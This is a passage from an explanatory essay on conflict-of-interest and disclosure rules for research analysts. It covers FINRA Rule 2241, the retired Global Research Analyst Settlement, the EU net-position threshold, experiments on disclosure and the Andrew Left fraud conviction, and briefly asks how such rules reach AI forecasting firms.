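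Much forecasting falls outside Rule 2241. The rule doesn't treat a document sent to fewer than 15 people as a research report, so an advisor forecasting a merger for one client wouldn't have to follow it. Commentary on economic, political or market conditions is also exempt, so the rule wouldn't cover an advisor who predicts a turbulent month for the market while holding options on an index. But people paid for personal investment advice usually have a separate duty to disclose material conflicts under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940.

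### Trading and pay

Rule 2241 also bars analysts from trading shares or derivatives "in a manner inconsistent with the research analyst's recommendation", unless their employer makes an exception for financial hardship. After a "buy" recommendation, the shareholder can keep the 1,000 shares but not sell them. Shorting 1,000 shares as a hedge would presumably break the rule too, since it is a sale. An analyst who wants a hedge would therefore have to set it up before recommending the shares.

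The rule is less clear about straddles. Buying a call fits a "buy" recommendation and buying a put fits a "sell", but the rule doesn't mention buying both. A "hold" recommendation is harder still to match with a straddle, because it doesn't predict a move in either direction and a straddle needs one to profit.

Another part of the rule bars analysts from using their knowledge of a report's content or timing to profit from trades before readers have had a reasonable chance to act on the report. An analyst who bought straddles the day before publishing surprising news would break this rule whichever way the price moved. But an analyst who had owned them for months could publish the news just before they expired, give readers time to react, and then sell without breaking the rule.

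The rules on pay are mostly about investment banking, the business of helping companies to raise money and carry out mergers. A brokerage can't base an analyst's pay on particular banking deals or on contributions to its banking business. A committee without investment bankers has to approve the pay each year, and has to consider three things:

- the analyst's productivity and the quality of the research
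- how well the recommended shares performed
- ratings from clients, colleagues and the sales force

The second of these is a rough way of paying for accuracy. The first and third allow rewards for research that generates trading commissions, since the ban covers only pay tied to banking.

Once a brokerage has covered a company's shares for a year, its research reports with ratings or price targets must also include a graph of the share price, marked with the dates when it changed its rating or target. A reader could use the graph to spot an analyst who revises constantly, but not to tell whether the revisions were justified, because the test for excess movement doesn't work on price targets.

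### The settlement that ended in 2025

Rule 2241 replaced a rule from the same period as the Global Research Analyst Settlement. Twelve firms had published biased research during the dot-com boom to win banking clients. In the settlement, they agreed to pay fines and keep research and banking apart. Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* lists information barriers, funding for independent research and standard disclosures among the requirements. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) adds that lawyers or compliance staff often had to sit in when analysts and bankers talked.

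These requirements no longer apply. The judgments, from 2003 and 2004, were written with the expectation that general rules would eventually replace them. According to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), the agency agreed on 5 December 2025 to end the remaining requirements, partly because Rule 2241 now covered the same conflicts. In *Time to Move On*, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, reports that the court has approved the change.

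Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the SEC, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that ending the settlement could make analysts corrupt again. Cook replied that Rule 2241 also applies to more than 250 other firms, and that the settlement hadn't prevented misconduct at the firms it covered. In 2014, analysts at several of them improperly tried to win business from a company planning to go public. So did an analyst at a firm outside the settlement, and FINRA punished them all under its own rules.

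None of this would have made much difference to the three analysts, since the settlement dealt with banking fees, not what analysts owned. Rule 2241 may change soon. FINRA (2026) lists research among the areas where it wants to "streamline rules", and was still consulting firms in the last quarter of 2026.

The SEC's Regulation Analyst Certification, also from 2003, is still in force. It requires analysts to certify that a report reflects their personal views and to state whether they were paid for the specific recommendation. The certificate doesn't cover what they own, so all three analysts could sign it. But the rule does forbid one effect of hedging. An analyst who can also bet on the merger may do best by reporting the market price, but presenting that price as a personal view would make the certificate false.

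### Europe counts the net position

European law starts from a broader duty. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts Delegated Regulation on presentation of investment recommendations* (2016), Article 20(1) of the Market Abuse Regulation requires anyone who produces or passes on investment recommendations to take reasonable care to present the information objectively, and to disclose their interests or any conflicts of interest concerning the investments they discuss.

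The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/958* (2016), which has applied since July 2016, sets out the details. It requires disclosures specific enough for readers to judge the "degree and nature" of an interest. Professional analysts and their employers must also say whether they have a net long or short position (long positions minus short ones) of more than 0.5% of the company's shares.

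If the target has 100 million shares, the threshold is 500,000 shares, worth $22 million at today's price of $44. All three analysts' positions are far smaller than that. If each position were 1,000 times as large, the shareholder would disclose a net long position, while the hedged analyst would have a net position of zero and nothing to disclose under this heading.

The straddle owner might have nothing to disclose either. The EU's method for calculating net positions counts an option by its delta. If the call has a delta of 0.5 and the put has a delta of −0.5, the straddle counts as zero shares.

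A very large straddle position could cross the threshold after the price moved, but the disclosure would then be misleading. Suppose a firm owns straddles on 10 million shares, and the delta of each call and put rises by 0.05 for every $1 increase in the share price. The firm would disclose that it is net long after a $1 rise, when it has the equivalent of a million shares, and net short after a $1 fall, even though it gains from large moves in either direction.

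The general duty to disclose interests should fill this gap, because options on a company's shares are clearly an interest in them. However, that duty leaves analysts to decide what readers need to know, while the threshold is a definite test that produces the wrong result for a straddle.

| What readers would learn | Shareholder | Hedged analyst | Straddle owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 2241 | Owns shares | Owns shares and has shorted shares | Owns calls and puts |
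| Regulation Analyst Certification | Nothing about holdings | Nothing about holdings | Nothing about holdings |
| EU threshold, if the position is large enough | Net long | Nothing | Nothing while the deltas cancel |
| EU general duty | Interest in the shares | Probably both positions | Probably the options |

### Did the rules make analysts more honest?

The best-known evidence concerns banking conflicts. Kadan and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, compared recommendations from before and after the settlement and the rules that came with it. Optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative. Before the change, analysts were more likely to be optimistic about a company if their employer did banking business with it, but afterwards this made no difference.

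The improvement was only partial. Analysts whose employers had banking ties to a company were still reluctant to issue pessimistic recommendations about it. Overall, neutral and pessimistic recommendations became more common but less informative. Many brokerages had also switched from five ratings to three, so the new labels may explain some of the change. It is hard to credit any one rule, because several came in at about the same time, soon after the dot-com crash had given analysts other reasons for caution.

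The rules also rely on readers to make good use of what analysts disclose, and experiments give some reason to doubt that they do. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of a jar of coins they had seen only briefly. Advisors who had seen it more closely gave them suggestions. Some advisors earned more when the guess was accurate and others when it was high, and some of the volunteers with a conflicted advisor knew about the conflict. The averages were roughly:

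| Advisor's incentive | Advisor's suggestion | Volunteer's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

The volunteers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were less accurate than those of volunteers who didn't know. The researchers suggest that advisors exaggerated more because they expected volunteers to discount their advice, and because the warning made them feel entitled to exaggerate.

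Later experiments found that the effect depends on how disclosure works. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who heard about a conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, since refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when somebody other than the advisor told them about the conflict, or when they could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisors choose whether to have a conflict. Advisors who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid one, and they gave better advice.

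Stock analysts are more like the advisors in the 2014 experiment, since they can usually choose whether to own the shares. But a rule based on net positions lets them avoid disclosure by hedging instead of selling. Even a reader who learns about a straddle can't correct for it by moving the forecast in one direction, because its owner may want to exaggerate good news, bad news or both. The volunteers with the coin jar could adjust downward, because they knew the suggestion was probably too high.

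### Andrew Left and positions that end after publication

Disclosure on the day of publication also reveals little about what the analyst owns a few hours later. The American short seller Andrew Left published reports and social media posts under the name Citron Research, often after betting on or against the companies they covered. On 1 June 2026, a jury in Los Angeles convicted him of taking part in a securities fraud scheme and of 12 further counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him of four others.

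The U.S. Attorney's Office gives an example from November 2018 in *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*. Left, Citron's founder, bought a position in the chipmaker Nvidia that included call options expiring in three days. He then posted that Citron was buying the shares and wrote, "We see $165 before we see $120." The shares were trading at about $143.64, so reaching $165 would have meant a 15% gain. Less than two hours later, Left sold the whole position with the shares at $150 to $151, for a profit of at least $960,000. The shares were back at $144 the next day.

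Left did own the position when he posted, and he didn't need the $165 forecast to come true. He only needed a quick rise in the share price to profit from his options, and the post helped cause one. According to prosecutors, Left made at least $21 million this way between 2018 and 2023, often using options that expired on the day of publication.

According to Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026), prosecutors argued that Left misled investors by announcing positions and target prices while secretly planning to trade the other way. The case didn't depend on his reports being false. Left replied that his research contained no false statements and that forcing people to disclose their trading plans would violate the right to free speech. The trial court rejected these arguments.

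Left's reports carried a disclaimer that Citron might trade at any time. Edwin Dorsey, who attended most of the trial, told Institutional Investor that prosecutors objected to the word "may" because Left already knew he would trade (*After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*). Other short sellers have since made their warnings more explicit. Muddy Waters used to say it intended to start closing "a substantial majority" of its short positions once it published, and has added "possibly all". Kerrisdale Capital tells readers to assume it shorted "lots and lots" of shares just before publishing and will buy lots back right afterwards.

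Left's conviction may not be final. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reports that he sought a mistrial because the jury had filled in an outdated form, which included a charge that wasn't part of the trial. He also planned to appeal after sentencing, which the judge had scheduled for 31 August.

A brokerage analyst who sold two hours after recommending a share would have broken Rule 2241 regardless of the disclaimer, but Citron wasn't a brokerage. The reasoning in Left's case could also apply to an advisor that truthfully says it has hedged all its shares but omits the important fact that it plans to buy back the shorted ones as soon as its forecast comes out. It is harder to apply to a straddle owner who says nothing about holdings. Selling the straddle after the price has moved doesn't contradict the forecast, because the straddle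 never depended on which way the price went.

### How far do the rules reach AI advisors?

Rule 2241 defines an analyst as a person who works for or with a brokerage and is mainly responsible for the substance of a report. An AI that drafts the report has no household or trading account to restrict. The brokerage and the employee responsible for the report must still disclose their own interests. But the more of the work the AI does, the less readers can learn about the report from the employee's holdings.

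The company that made the AI may matter more, and the rule doesn't fully cover its positions. A brokerage that distributes another firm's research has to disclose its own conflicts of interest, such as owning 1% of the company the research covers, but not what the other firm owns. An AI forecasting company could therefore hold straddles on a share and sell research on it to a brokerage, which wouldn't have to disclose the position. The brokerage would be at fault only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the research wasn't objective.

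FINRA is drafting guidance on AI tools and held a roundtable on them in September 2026. In July, it had proposed changes to how brokerages review their communications with the public, partly because of AI, according to Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210 Focusing on Modernizing Supervision and Review* (2026). That proposal covers the supervision of what brokerages publish and doesn't address what they or their AI suppliers own.

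The European duty covers companies as well as people, so an AI company that published share recommendations in the EU would have to disclose its interests. But the duty applies only to recommendations about financial investments, so it wouldn't cover a forecast of who will be mayor of Seoul, even if the forecaster had bet on the election.

The SEC came closest to a rule for AI advisors in July 2023, when it proposed one on "predictive data analytics". It would have applied to brokerages and investment advisers that used algorithms to predict or guide investors' behaviour. If using the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, and disclosing it wouldn't have been enough. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with several other proposals.

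Even that rule might have missed a hedged or straddling advisor. It defined a conflict as the use of technology that takes the firm's interests into account. If the forecasting model had no data on the firm's straddles, its output might not have counted as conflicted, even though staff could still choose which forecasts to publish and when.

### Ban, disclose or require a stake?

Rule 2241 allows brokerages to ban analysts from holding shares, options or other derivatives of the companies they cover. A ban applies equally to shareholders, hedged analysts and straddle owners, so nobody has to work out whether their positions cancel out. FINRA's *Research Analyst Rules* justifies its other prohibitions on the similar ground that some conflicts are "too pronounced to be cured by disclosure".

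A ban also helps if the client pays for accuracy, because an analyst who can't bet on the merger has no reason to report the market price instead of their own belief.

But a ban doesn't give anyone a reason to investigate. An analyst on a fixed salary with no holdings has as little to gain from calling an antitrust lawyer as the hedged analyst does. Activist short sellers pay for their research with trading profits, and some of the companies that Andrew Left criticised later attracted regulators' attention for fraud. Frank Zhang of Yale told Bloomberg Government, in *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers*, that the verdict would scare short sellers "into silence".

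Disclosure keeps that incentive, but its form matters. The three analysts could state what they would gain or lose at several share prices, and when they plan to trade. The straddle owner would disclose a gain of $2,000 if the shares were at $50 or $30 when the options expired, and a loss of $4,000 if they were still at $44. These figures are easier to understand than a list of calls and puts, and they cover hedges without special rules. But this disclosure would be costly for a large fund because other traders could act on its plans first, which Perry wanted to avoid when it bought its Mylan shares.

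The case for requiring an unhedged stake is that advisors should lose money when their advice is bad. Suppose an advisor has to buy 1,000 of the target's shares at $44 before recommending them, and keep them unhedged until the merger closes or fails. The price implies a 0.7 chance of closing. If the advisor believes the chance is 0.6, it values the shares at $42 each and expects to lose $2,000 by recommending them. If it believes the chance is 0.8, it expects to make $2,000.

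The stake discourages the advisor from recommending shares it considers overpriced, but it doesn't reward an accurate probability. An advisor that believes the probability is 0.8 has to hold the same 1,000 shares whether it publishes 0.8 or 0.95. The stake also gives the advisor much more reason to interfere than an accuracy fee would. Raising the chance of the merger by 0.1 is worth $2,000 to an advisor who owns the shares, compared with $40 to one who reported 0.7 for a $1,000 accuracy fee.

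The details would be hard to enforce as well. If the advisor could sell early, it could publish a forecast of 0.9, wait for clients to push the price towards $48, and take up to $4,000 in profit, much as Left did with Nvidia. Regulators would also have to look for hedges arranged privately with a bank, as most of Perry's were. Making the stake larger for more extreme forecasts would give the advisor a reason to state the right probability. But a stake that varies in the right way is equivalent to a proper scoring rule, and a client could use such a rule to pay the advisor without asking it to own shares.
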